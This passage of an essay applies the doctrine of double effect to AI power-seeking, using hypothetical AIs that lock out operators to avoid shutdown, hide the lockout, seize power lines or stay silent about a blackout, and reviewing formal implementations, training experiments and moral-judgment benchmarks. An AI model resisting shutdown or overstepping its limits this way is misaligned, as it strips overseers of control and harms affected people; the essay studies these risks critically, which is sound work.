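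As with Bratman's marks of intention, an agent adjusts its behaviour to secure what it intends. If the operators in the shutdown variant find a backup console that still works, the AI has a reason to disable it and then look for others. It may also have a reason to hide what it is doing, since operators who know about the lockout are more likely to find a way round it.

In the pollution variant, the town could install air filters in every house, and the AI would have no reason to interfere with them. It also wouldn't help pay for them, and it might build a second generator that produced more smoke than the filters could handle. A side effect can be as dangerous as an intended harm, and much larger, but the AI's plan doesn't depend on people failing to prevent it.

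That holds only if the remedy leaves the AI's means alone. If the town demanded a chimney filter that cut the generator's output by a third, the AI would have a reason to resist to protect its electricity, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it wanted the town to breathe smoke. The town could check by offering to replace the lost power. If the AI then accepted the filter, it had not been defending the smoke.

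## Does double effect forbid an AI to seek power, or permit it?

The doctrine of double effect neither forbids nor permits power-seeking in general. It applies to particular acts, and an AI can gain power by buying a generator or by emptying someone's bank account. An act must meet all of the doctrine's conditions, and some ways of seeking power fail at least one of them regardless of what the AI intended.

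### Acts that fail whatever the AI intends

The first traditional condition requires the act to be good in itself or at least neutral, which rules out theft and fraud. In the diversion variant of the valley case, the AI takes over a power line that belongs to other people, so a defender of the traditional doctrine can condemn the act without deciding whether the AI intends the town to lose electricity.

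This condition rules out some of an AI's most tempting options, such as theft. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a power-seeking AI will acquire resources in whatever way costs it least, which may mean trying to steal them. An AI that met the condition would have to buy, earn or build what it needed.

The condition relies on moral rules that double effect doesn't supply, such as rules about who owns a power line and who may switch off a machine. Cancelling a password, a neutral act for an administrator, is wrong in kind only if whoever does it lacks the authority, as the valley AI presumably does. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) quotes a rule about authority from the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in January 2026. Under this rule, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", much as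 a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anyone applying the rule still has to know which ways of gaining power are legitimate.

Someone who holds the weighted version of double effect will probably treat theft as a strong objection that a large enough good can override. Few people would blame an AI for taking an idle generator without permission if it did so to keep a hospital's ventilators running.

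### Harm as a means, by action or by silence

The ban on harmful means allows the AI to get electricity, and it allows the smoke in the pollution variant. It forbids diverting the line if taking the line and depriving the town of electricity are the same fact, and it forbids the lockout in the shutdown variant if losing control of the machine is a harm.

An AI can also use harm as a means by doing nothing. McMahan imagines a passer-by who finds an accident victim who will die within a day without immediate first aid. She is willing to help, despite a small risk of catching a fatal disease from his blood, until she notices his organ donor card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she only calls an ambulance, which will keep him alive long enough for surgeons to use his organs. McMahan thinks the passer-by could permissibly have refused to give first aid because of the risk, but that letting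 the man die for his organs is especially objectionable.

Suppose the valley AI notices that the town's substation is about to fail. It could easily warn the town, but it keeps quiet because a town without power will sell its line cheaply. The AI steals nothing and the sale is legal, but its plan depends on the blackout, so the purchase violates the ban on harmful means.

### How good does the end have to be?

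An AI with a trivial goal fails the proportionality condition whatever it intends. If the valley AI is computing digits of pi that nobody needs, finishing can't justify making a town ill, even as a side effect. The payoff of 10 in the earlier calculations doesn't change this, because it measures how much the AI values finishing, not how much good finishing does.

A valuable goal may also justify less than it seems to, because only the good that the harmful act adds counts. Suppose the computation will lead to a better treatment for asthma, and the AI could finish it in June with the electricity it already has, or in March with the generator. The AI then has to weigh the illness that the generator's smoke causes in the town against three months of earlier treatment.

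Convergent subgoals are especially hard to justify here. An AI that gathers electricity because it would help with almost any goal may not yet know what it will use it for. The town's illness is definite, while the only benefit to weigh against it is the chance that the extra electricity will be useful, which the AI could claim about acquiring almost anything.

The agent's role matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Cataldo lists five considerations that Catholic moralists use to judge proportion, including how strong a duty the agent has to prevent what is bad. An AI that ran the town's grid would therefore need a weightier reason to let the lights go out than an AI that only bought power from it.

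An AI with a bad goal also has less excuse for not taking precautions. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, McMahan considers whether soldiers may put their own safety ahead of civilians' safety. He thinks soldiers whose war has unjust aims can't possibly be permitted to do this, since they would be killing extra innocent people to make an unjust war safer for themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI that shouldn't be pursuing its goal can't justify harming the town on the grounds that sparing it would make the goal harder to achieve.

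### Paying to do less harm

Michael Walzer's demand that people make sacrifices to reduce the harm they foresee comes from his work on war. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) retells his example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer thought people should expect this of a soldier and didn't regard it as heroism.

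Luban explains that without Walzer's requirement, soldiers could avoid blame just by concentrating on the military target and then doing exactly what they were going to do anyway. An AI that can choose how to describe its own aims could avoid blame at least as easily. Walzer's requirement is harder to evade because it concerns what the agent does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists similar rules from the customary law of war. Armies must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, warn them of attacks where circumstances permit, and move civilians under their control away from military targets where feasible. In the pollution variant, the AI could warn the town and run the generator only when the wind blew the other way. It could also buy the clean generator, which would cost it 3 instead of 1.

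It is harder to say how much the agent must give up to reduce the harm. Luban points out that the law never defines "feasible". In the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed from a high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, reportedly with less precision and more civilian casualties. Walzer doesn't expect soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation. An AI should probably have to go further than a soldier, because the value of soldiers' own lives partly limits what can be demanded of them. The valley AI would give up only 2 units of something it wants.

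*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would make this kind of sacrifice. Each of nine models drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used 2 units. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. The deaths didn't help with the harvest, so they were side effects.

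Some instructions included a line saying that the models' morality would count towards their team's score, but didn't specify what morality required. Five of the six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals when given that line, while all six drove over more than 84 per cent without it. The models understood the controls, because every model avoided almost all the rocks, which used up 10 units of fuel when hit. It was also possible to spare animals and still harvest well. GPT-5.6 Terra killed only three animals under the moral instructions and was also the best harvester.

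The moral instruction became less effective when Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about how the tractor worked. Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 3 to 18 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39 per cent. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. Most of these models could meet Walzer's demand, but they did so reliably only when the instructions included a reminder.

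### Verdicts on the valley

The table assumes that the computation has ordinary commercial value, that the operators are entitled to stop it, and that the AI could afford a clean generator.

| Condition | Pollution | Diversion | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act is permissible in kind | Passes, if the AI may build there | Fails, because the line belongs to others | Fails, because the AI has no authority to remove the operators |
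| The harm is not a means | Passes | Fails, if taking the line is the same fact as depriving the town | Fails, if losing control is a harm |
| The end is weighty enough | Passes only if the illness is mild | Fails, because lives are at risk | Fails, if the operators may need to prevent serious harm |
| The AI avoids needless harm | Fails until it buys the clean generator | Fails, because it could build its own supply | Fails, because it could ask for more time |
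| **Verdict** | Forbidden as it stands, but easy to put right | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Suppose the computation will produce a vaccine for an epidemic that is killing thousands of people, and no method that does less harm will work in time. The pollution variant then passes. Under the traditional doctrine, the diversion and the lockout still fail, because a better end can't justify a forbidden act or means. Under the weighted version, whether they pass depends on how much harm they do and how many lives the vaccine would save.

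### The weighted version at high stakes

Suppose that harm counts five times as much when an AI uses it as a means, and that an act is permissible only if its benefit is greater than the weighted harm. A harm of 3 used as a means then counts as 15, so an act with a benefit of 10 is forbidden, though it would be permissible if the harm were a side effect. An act with a benefit of 100 is permissible even if the harm is a means.

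In general, the rule allows an intended harm of up to a fifth of the benefit, so a benefit of 10 permits a harm of 2, and a benefit of a million permits a harm of 200,000. An AI doing office work would rarely find a benefit large enough to justify seriously harming anyone as a means, but one that believed the future of civilisation depended on its work could justify almost any harm. Giving intended harm more weight raises the benefit required, but a large enough benefit would still justify the harm. If intended harm counted fifty times, a harm of 3 would be ruled out for a benefit of 100 but allowed for one of 1,000.

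The rule is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an intended harm of 3 would bring a benefit of 4. Weighted fivefold, the harm counts as 15, so the rule should block the action. But if the AI overestimates the benefit fivefold, it compares 15 with 20 and goes ahead, as it would have done with accurate figures and no extra weight on intended harm.

An absolute ban on using certain harms as a means doesn't weaken as the stakes rise, but it forbids Foot's trapped cavers to save themselves by blowing up the man stuck in the exit. It also protects people only from the harms it covers, so if it covers killing but not loss of control, an AI could still lock out its operators as a means to an important enough goal.

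### Catastrophes that nobody aims at

The best argument that the doctrine permits too much is that its ban on harmful means might not cover the worst harm an AI causes, because that harm could be a side effect. For example, an AI that covered a continent's farmland with solar panels could cause a famine, but its plan would not require anyone to starve.

A defender can correctly reply that the proportionality condition forbids the panels, because hardly any good is proportionate to a famine. But this concedes a lot, since anyone who weighed the harm against the good would condemn the panels, whether or not they thought intention mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics complain that the condition is vague, and that more specific moral principles, once spelled out, are what actually justify causing harm. The critics have a point in the farmland case.

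Small harms can also add up if the AI ignores each one when it applies the conditions. Suppose it builds 1,000 small generators, each of which does 0.01 units of harm and brings 0.005 units of benefit. If the AI counts the harm accurately, it will build none of them. If it rounds each harm down to zero, it will build them all and do 10 units of harm for 5 of benefit. If every generator did more good than harm and the effects simply added up, the whole set would also do more good than harm, although the town could still object that it bore all the harm.

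One remedy is to judge the AI's whole plan or policy. If the AI always meant to build 1,000 generators, each is a step in a single project, and the assessor can ask whether that project is proportionate. If it builds one whenever it runs short of electricity, the assessor can judge that policy instead. Neither approach works when a thousand companies each have an AI that builds one generator. Double effect applies to each agent's own act, so someone else, such as a regulator, would have to assess the total smoke.

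### Harm that may never happen

Much of the harm from power-seeking may never happen, since an AI that locks out its operators may still work perfectly. McMahan's version of double effect sets aside slight risks that the agent merely foresees, such as the uncle's chance of being struck by lightning, because most human activities carry some. His special objection applies to foreseen harm only if that harm is at least highly probable.

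That threshold works better for errands than for lockouts. Suppose a lockout carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10. If this risk falls below the threshold, the ban on harmful means doesn't cover it, but the AI must still count it when judging proportion.

Absolute bans have trouble with risk too. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that a ban on every act that might cause serious harm would rule out almost everything an AI could do. A ban that applied only above some probability of harm would let the AI act, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. Such a ban would also give the AI no reason to prefer the less terrible of two forbidden acts, such as killing a thousand people rather than killing everyone.

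A cut-off is even less effective when acts are repeated. If the ban starts at a 5 per cent chance of disaster, an act with a 1 per cent chance is allowed. But an AI that performs 100 such acts has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, if the risks are independent.

### When every use of people counts

The doctrine forbids too much if it counts every use of people against an act. Reibetanz (1998) criticises one such justification for the doctrine in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* because it implies that benefiting people as a means is also wrong. An AI that paid electricians well to install its generator would be using them to get power, but they would have nothing to complain about.

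Even if the objection is limited to harmful uses, competition remains a problem. If the valley AI outbids a factory for a block of electricity, the factory loses out, and the AI may have intended that. McMahan suggests that people who take part in markets implicitly consent to some harms of this kind. That explains why the factory has no special complaint, but it is less convincing for a household that has to buy electricity from somebody and never chose to compete with a data centre.

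Some harmful means protect the people they affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient intends to impose a risk of death, because accepting that risk is how the patient escapes a larger one. Similarly, an AI that runs a grid might cut off electricity to a street for an hour so that a fallen cable doesn't electrocute anyone. It intends the residents to lose their electricity, and it is right to do so. A rule against depriving people of power as a means would forbid this.

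A workable version of the doctrine therefore needs an exception for people's own protection as well as one for consent. An AI could misuse the protection exception by persuading itself that it was locking people out for their own good, so it matters a great deal who decides whether it applies.

### Who judges what is proportionate?

An unsupervised AI has to judge proportion itself. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance that tells Claude to weigh the costs and benefits of actions that might cause harm and "make a judgment call". The costs depend on how severe and reversible the harm is, whether Claude is its proximate cause, and how far Claude is responsible. The benefits include the indirect value to Anthropic of Claude helping people. Human professionals have to make similar judgements, often with an employer's interests in mind.

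Luban gives a reason to take some of these decisions away from the agent. A soldier under fire has a natural reason to prefer his own life to a stranger's, while an officer writing the rules of engagement at headquarters has no such reason and has more time to think. The valley AI may not fear for its life, but it has a stake in the computation and will probably overestimate the value of finishing it. The town or an independent regulator would be a better judge of how much smoke the computation is worth.

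The AI may also be wrong about morality. D'Alessandro argues that people should be no more confident in an AI's moral judgement than they are that four things are all true: its rules are correct, training instilled them reliably, it can apply them to real cases, and it can approximate the right answer when it can't apply them directly. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 per cent.

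D'Alessandro adds that safety measures are usually reversible, whereas the most extreme harms often aren't. Operators who stop a useful computation by mistake can normally restart it, but an AI that locks them out by mistake has removed the people best placed to correct it. Proportion should therefore count more heavily against a lockout than against most acts with the same expected harm, particularly when only the AI thinks the lockout is justified.

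### A rule-following AI that is still dangerous

D'Alessandro mainly argues that an AI could follow respectable moral rules and still endanger humanity. He considers deontological rules, which make some acts wrong for reasons other than their overall results. One common rule is that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Everyone who is born suffers some pain. If having a child counts as causing that pain, and the good in the child's life isn't dramatically greater, the rule implies that people shouldn't have children.

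An AI that accepted this conclusion might expect people to make it help create vast numbers of new people, for instance by settling other planets. It might disable humanity first to avoid taking part in what it regarded as an enormous wrong. A more scrupulous AI might try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro also suggests that it could permissibly acquire a large share of the resources civilisation needs and refuse to sell them at affordable prices, to make having children unattractive.

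He reaches similar results from rules about consent, and argues that theories that don't add up harms to different people offer little protection against catastrophe. His argument relies on these other deontological principles rather than on double effect, which would block one of its steps. Parents don't use their child's future pain as a means to anything, so that pain is a side effect. If only intended harm gets extra weight, having a child is permissible as long as the good in the child's life gives a serious enough reason.

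Double effect would be less reliable at restraining an AI that had already concluded, on other grounds, that it should wipe out humanity. An absolute ban on killing innocent people as a means would stop it. A version that only gives intended harm extra weight probably would not. D'Alessandro compares about 10¹⁰ people alive today with estimates of 10²³ or more possible future lives. If the AI regarded creating each of those lives as a harm as serious as killing someone now, intended harm would have to count at least ten trillion times as much to stop it.

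Under double effect, the purpose of an AI's purchases of vital resources can determine whether they are permitted. D'Alessandro's AI buys up food and fuel to raise prices, because the hardship would discourage people from having children. Its purchases are legal, but they violate the ban on harmful means unless people's participation in the market counts as consent. Another AI might buy the same resources to run its computers, without aiming to affect whether anyone has children. The hardship would then be a side effect, and only proportion and the duty to take precautions would count against the purchases.

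D'Alessandro notes that libertarian theories, which give great weight to property rights, already have trouble with cases where someone buys up all of a scarce resource that others need to live. Many libertarians agree that property rights must give way in some such cases, but it isn't clear which of their principles justifies this. If there is a sound rule against cornering the supply of food, both AIs break it, and their purchases fail the first condition of double effect.

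## What happens when the doctrine is built into an AI?

Designers who want an AI to treat harmful means differently from harmful side effects can write the doctrine of double effect as rules that a program checks before acting, build it into the training objective, or train the AI on answers that follow written principles. Researchers have tried all three. With each method, someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harms and how to describe a plan.

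### Rules that a program can check

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic so that a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises, could check whether an act complies. The program needs general statements about how the world works, a description of the situation, a list of forbidden acts, a number for how good or bad each effect is, and the agent's intentions. An act passes if it meets four conditions:

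1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a chosen threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

An informal version of the doctrine adds the condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

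To test the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether it can still derive the good effect. If it can't, it classifies the bad effect as a means to the good one.

The program was tested on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people, each death counts as −1, and the net benefit must be greater than 0.5. The program starts from the premise that the agent ought to save the two people and infers that the agent intends to save them. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If every statement about that person is deleted, the trolley still turns and the two people still live, so the death is a side effect and the act passes. In the second case, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. If the statements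 about that person are deleted, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so the push fails the fourth condition, though it meets the first three.

The test removes the whole person, not just the death, so an agent can't escape it by claiming to need only a heavy body on the track. For the same reason, the test can miss harm that consists of removing someone as an obstacle. Suppose the bad effect in the shutdown variant of the valley case is that the operators have no access to the controls. Deleting every statement about the operators also deletes the rule that they will stop the computation if they can. The program can still derive that the computation finishes, so it classifies the lockout as a side effect. The third condition would catch the lockout only if someone had listed it among the AI's intentions.

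Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means far from perfect, and they sketch another for programs that plan by chaining actions together. On this definition, an effect is a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. Suppose the valley AI plans to cancel the operators' access, finish the computation and deliver the result. If the plan records that finishing the computation requires the operators to be locked out, the lockout counts as a means.

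Applying either definition requires information that many AI systems don't provide. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, but nobody could tell them apart by watching this choice. A checker therefore can't verify that a system complies if the system reveals only its actions, and asking it what it intends means trusting it to answer honestly. Knowing what the system values isn't enough either, because an agent might not intend an outcome it values if it doesn't expect to achieve it.

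Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that researchers have since used the same logic to model several versions of double effect, and they outline better ways to automate its proofs. Faster proofs don't help with the harder problem of finding out what the system intends.

### HERA and the engineer's diagram

Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel took a different approach in HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents" they introduced in 2017. An engineer gives HERA a causal model of a situation, and it checks whether the model satisfies a formula expressing a moral principle. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), HERA's principles draw on double effect, adding up consequences, and the Pareto principle from economics. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation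 of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes another principle its developers have added, a Kantian rule against treating people merely as means.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains how Juno, a later version of HERA, handles double effect. The engineer lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and their utilities, the causal mechanisms that connect them, and what the agent intends. Juno applies much the same tests of intention, means and overall benefit as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, but it counts a bad consequence as a means if that consequence causes a good one in the engineer's model. In the paper's example, a smart home controls the lights when there is a fire after dark, and the engineer has to specify even that turning the lights on causes them to be on.

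Applied to the trolley cases, these conditions permit the agent to pull the lever, because the man's death on the side track doesn't cause anyone's rescue. Whether they permit the push depends on which variables the engineer includes in the diagram. If the diagram shows the man's death stopping the trolley, a bad consequence causes a good one, and the conditions forbid the push. But if the engineer includes the collision as a separate, neutral event, as in one model of the loop trolley, they permit the push unless the engineer has listed the death as something the agent intends.

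This approach handles the lockout better. If the engineer assigns a negative value to the operators' loss of access and draws an arrow from that loss to the finished computation, the lockout fails the test. However, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that people have to build HERA's causal diagrams in advance and that the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. An engineer who hadn't thought of a lockout would have left it out of the diagram, so the program couldn't have checked it.

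### An objective that ignores what harm would gain

Another method changes what the AI has reason to do, so that nobody needs to inspect its plans one by one. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for but easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. They want an agent that may affect a delicate variable but gains nothing by doing so.

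Let Z be the protected variable. Ordinary training scores an act by its expected utility, including any benefit the agent gets from changing Z. A path-specific objective scores the act as though Z were unaffected by it:

ordinary score = EU(act, with Z as the act would make it)

path-specific score = EU(act, with Z as a default act would leave it)

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent can shove them into a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person and earns 10. In the path-specific objective, Z is the person's position, which the calculation holds at "on the path". The calculation therefore gives the short way a reward of 0 even if the agent shoves the person, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1. If the person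 falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short way, since it didn't push them in to clear the route.

The same calculation stops the valley AI from locking out its operators. For an ordinary AI, the lockout has an expected value of 9, after subtracting 1 for cancelling their access. If Z is the operators' access and the default is to leave it alone, the objective is calculated as if they can still stop the computation. The lockout then scores −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

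The objective doesn't prevent side effects. If Z is the air over the town, the AI in the pollution variant still scores 9 for building its generator, because it never needed the air to be dirty and so the smoke isn't counted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that an agent with no reason to interfere with Z is unlikely to damage it.

The path-specific objective can even make side effects worse, because removing every incentive to control the air also removes the incentive to keep it clean. Suppose the company fines the AI 5 for smoke. The dirty generator is then worth 4 to an ordinary AI and the clean one 7, so an ordinary AI buys the clean one. If the air is the protected variable, the path-specific objective is calculated as if the air were clean whichever generator the AI buys, so the fine is left out. The dirty generator then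 scores 9 and the clean one still scores 7, so the AI buys the dirty one.

Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulated website that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. The recommender earned a reward for each click, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. An ordinary recommender gradually cultivated users whose tastes were easy to predict. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones kept showing users more of what they already liked.

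The result also depends on which act is the default. In the earlier example of the failing substation, the AI stays quiet because a blackout will make the town sell its power line cheaply. If silence is the default, the objective treats the blackout as given, so the AI can profit from it and has no reason to spend anything on a warning. If the default is to warn the town, the calculation no longer includes the cheap sale.

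The AI can also end up choosing a harmful means because of how the designer draws the causal diagram. In the diversion variant, suppose Z is the town's electricity. With the chain diagram, holding the town's supply fixed means the AI gets no current, so taking the line scores −1. With the fork, taking the line scores 9, because the calculation assumes that the AI and the town can both have the current. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that choosing which ones to protect is a complicated ethical decision.

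### Penalties on side effects

Other researchers have tried to limit an AI's effects whether or not it intends them. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their own method with two from 2020, one by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli and the other by Krakovna and colleagues. In its simplest form, such a penalty makes the score:

EU(act) − λ × (change in Z compared with the default)

where λ sets how much each unit of change costs. If the penalty for smoke comes to 10, the dirty generator is worth −1 and the clean one 7, so the AI buys the clean one. The AI's reason for making smoke doesn't enter into it.

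A fixed penalty for a harm ignores the distinction that double effect draws between harm a plan depends on and harm that is only a side effect. A penalty of 10 for a lockout, for example, is the same whether the plan depends on the lockout or the lockout merely follows from moving the computation to a cheaper site. A penalty on any change would also discourage an AI from cleaning air that was already dirty.

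The AI may also accept a penalty if the gain is large enough. If finishing the computation were worth 100 instead of 10, a lockout with a penalty of 10 would still score 89, so the AI would go ahead. Under the path-specific objective, the lockout would score −1, as before, because nothing gained through it counts. The path-specific objective therefore works like an absolute ban on using the protected variable as a means, while the penalty works more like the proportionality condition. Double effect has both parts, so a designer who wanted to reproduce it would need to combine them.

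### Training on written principles

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered it an open question whether existing methods could teach a machine a principle as complex as double effect. With language models, designers can now try this using ordinary prose. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four "constitutions", each a list of ten articles. Three represented consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an assistant that takes all its goals from humans.

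The deontological constitution includes the doctrine by name. Under Article V, intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, but harm foreseen as a side effect may be permissible. Article VII forbids using people merely as means. The document leaves open whether the ban is absolute. Its first two articles allow no exceptions for good results, while the last mentions exceptions that moderate deontologists accept in catastrophic circumstances.

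The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They asked it questions such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. A much larger model criticised and rewrote its answers to fit one of the constitutions, and the researchers trained the small model on the results. They trained each model on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. For each constitution, the safety examples covered a broad range of topics for one model, only harassment for another, and only illegal acts for a third.

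They tested all twelve models on 240 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that another AI judged harmful.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate to humans | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

The starting model gave harmful answers 92.1 per cent of the time, and every constitution greatly reduced that rate, even with narrow training. The broad deontological and consequentialist models did not differ significantly.

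The training also changed how often the models agreed with abstract moral statements, which it hadn't covered. The original model agreed with 61 per cent of the utilitarian statements and 63 per cent of the deontological ones. After broad deontological training, agreement with the utilitarian statements fell to 16 per cent, while agreement with the deontological ones stayed at 63 per cent. Deontological training on harassment alone raised agreement with the deontological statements to 96 per cent.

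These results concern whole constitutions, so they can't show what Article V contributed. Refusing to help someone smear a colleague doesn't require a view about side effects, and all four constitutions led to a refusal. To isolate the article's effect, researchers could train one model with it and another without it, then give both pairs of cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

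The harmful requests also reveal little about power-seeking. The virtue-ethics constitution produced the lowest rate of harmful answers with broad training, yet its Article VIII forbids the assistant to will its own shutdown "as an act of humiliation". The article accepts "reasoned termination", but an AI following it would have to judge which kind of shutdown its operators had in mind. D'Alessandro's warning that an AI can follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous applies even to a model that refuses nearly every harmful request.

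### Do language models judge harmful means more severely?

People often judge in line with double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007) in which participants' answers to trolley problems fit the doctrine whatever their background or moral outlook. The match isn't perfect, since people also tend to accept turning the trolley in one case where doing so uses a person's death as a means. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2015 experiment on human judgments doesn't test this, because it used the same track layout throughout. People may also want something different from machines than from humans. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) in which people judged such dilemmas differently when a robot had to choose.

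Most tests of the doctrine in language models compare the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave both cases to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven would pull the lever, which saves five people but kills one, and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose. Six wouldn't push a man off the footbridge to save the five, Gemini would, and Mistral again declined to choose.

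Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested ten small and medium-sized models repeatedly on 90 dilemmas and found a similar pattern. All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90 per cent of runs. Nine refused to push in more than half of runs, even when explicitly told to put saving lives first. Under those instructions, the models were even less willing to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or to kill a healthy patient for organs.

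In the footbridge case, both studies change two things at once. The man's body becomes a means of stopping the trolley, and the agent has to physically push him. A model that rejected only physical violence would give the same answers as one that rejected harmful means. Neuman and colleagues point out both changes, but the reasons they recorded don't show which mattered. Only Claude's reason was that the man would be used as an instrument. The other five models that refused to push cited direct, active or intentional killing, or murder.

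The harms in the lifeboat and transplant cases are both means, since the passenger is an obstacle and the patient is a resource. Both harms also involve violence against someone's body, so these cases don't separate the two factors either. Singh and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught models to avoid answers that resemble direct harm, and that this avoidance only looks like following a moral principle.

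*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a wider range of cases. The models judged 100 scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems, with and without extra reasoning. All five approved of pulling the lever. GPT-5.5 wrote that the worker on the side track wasn't being used as a means, as people are in some other versions, although it labelled its own answer utilitarian. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including the footbridge versions.

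Madur's set also includes the loop case, which would make a better comparison. The agent pulls a lever in both the loop and the ordinary side-track case, but hitting the man is a means only in the loop. If a model approved of one and not the other, physical contact couldn't explain the difference. But Madur sorts the scenarios by how much the models agreed, not by whether the harm was a means.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents language models with 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The dilemmas vary in the number of people on each side and in details such as age, gender and social status. Whoever dies, the death is a side effect of steering away from someone else. The researchers sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable,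 and none concerns using people as means.

None of these four experiments therefore isolates the distinction between means and side effects. The first two are equally consistent with models that have absorbed the doctrine and models that avoid descriptions of hands-on killing. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two cases. In one, the agent opens a trapdoor by remote control to drop a man in front of the trolley, which uses him as a means without touching him. In the other, the agent knocks a man off the footbridge while running to reach a lever, which kills him by force as a side effect.

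### From verdicts to conduct

Even a clean result on such a test would show only how a model judges a case described to it. Madur and Neuman and colleagues both caution that the models may be repeating familiar answers, since trolley problems appear in many books and articles that models train on. The description also tells the model who will die and how, whereas the valley AI would have to notice for itself that cancelling a password harms someone and that its plan depends on that harm.

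The reasons a model gives are no more reliable as a guide. Samway and colleagues found that models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained a decision they had already made. In Madur's experiment, extra reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the moral theory the model claimed to use in 9 to 19 per cent.

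A model can also cite a principle while breaking it. Singh and colleagues instructed Command-R 7B to put human safety ahead of robots in a case about a high-rise fire. It chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, and justified this as putting humans first because the robots could rescue people in future.

Trained reluctance to describe violence might not extend to power-seeking. Pushing a man off a bridge looks like killing in any wording, but a lockout may take only a single command that administrators use every day. In the harvest simulation of Brazilek and colleagues, most of the reasoning models reliably spared the animals only when reminded of morality, though they probably wouldn't praise needless killing if asked. To learn whether an AI treats harmful means differently from harmful side effects in practice, researchers would have to give it real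 tasks that it could complete in two ways and record which it chooses. One way would work by harming someone, and the other would cause the same harm as a side effect.
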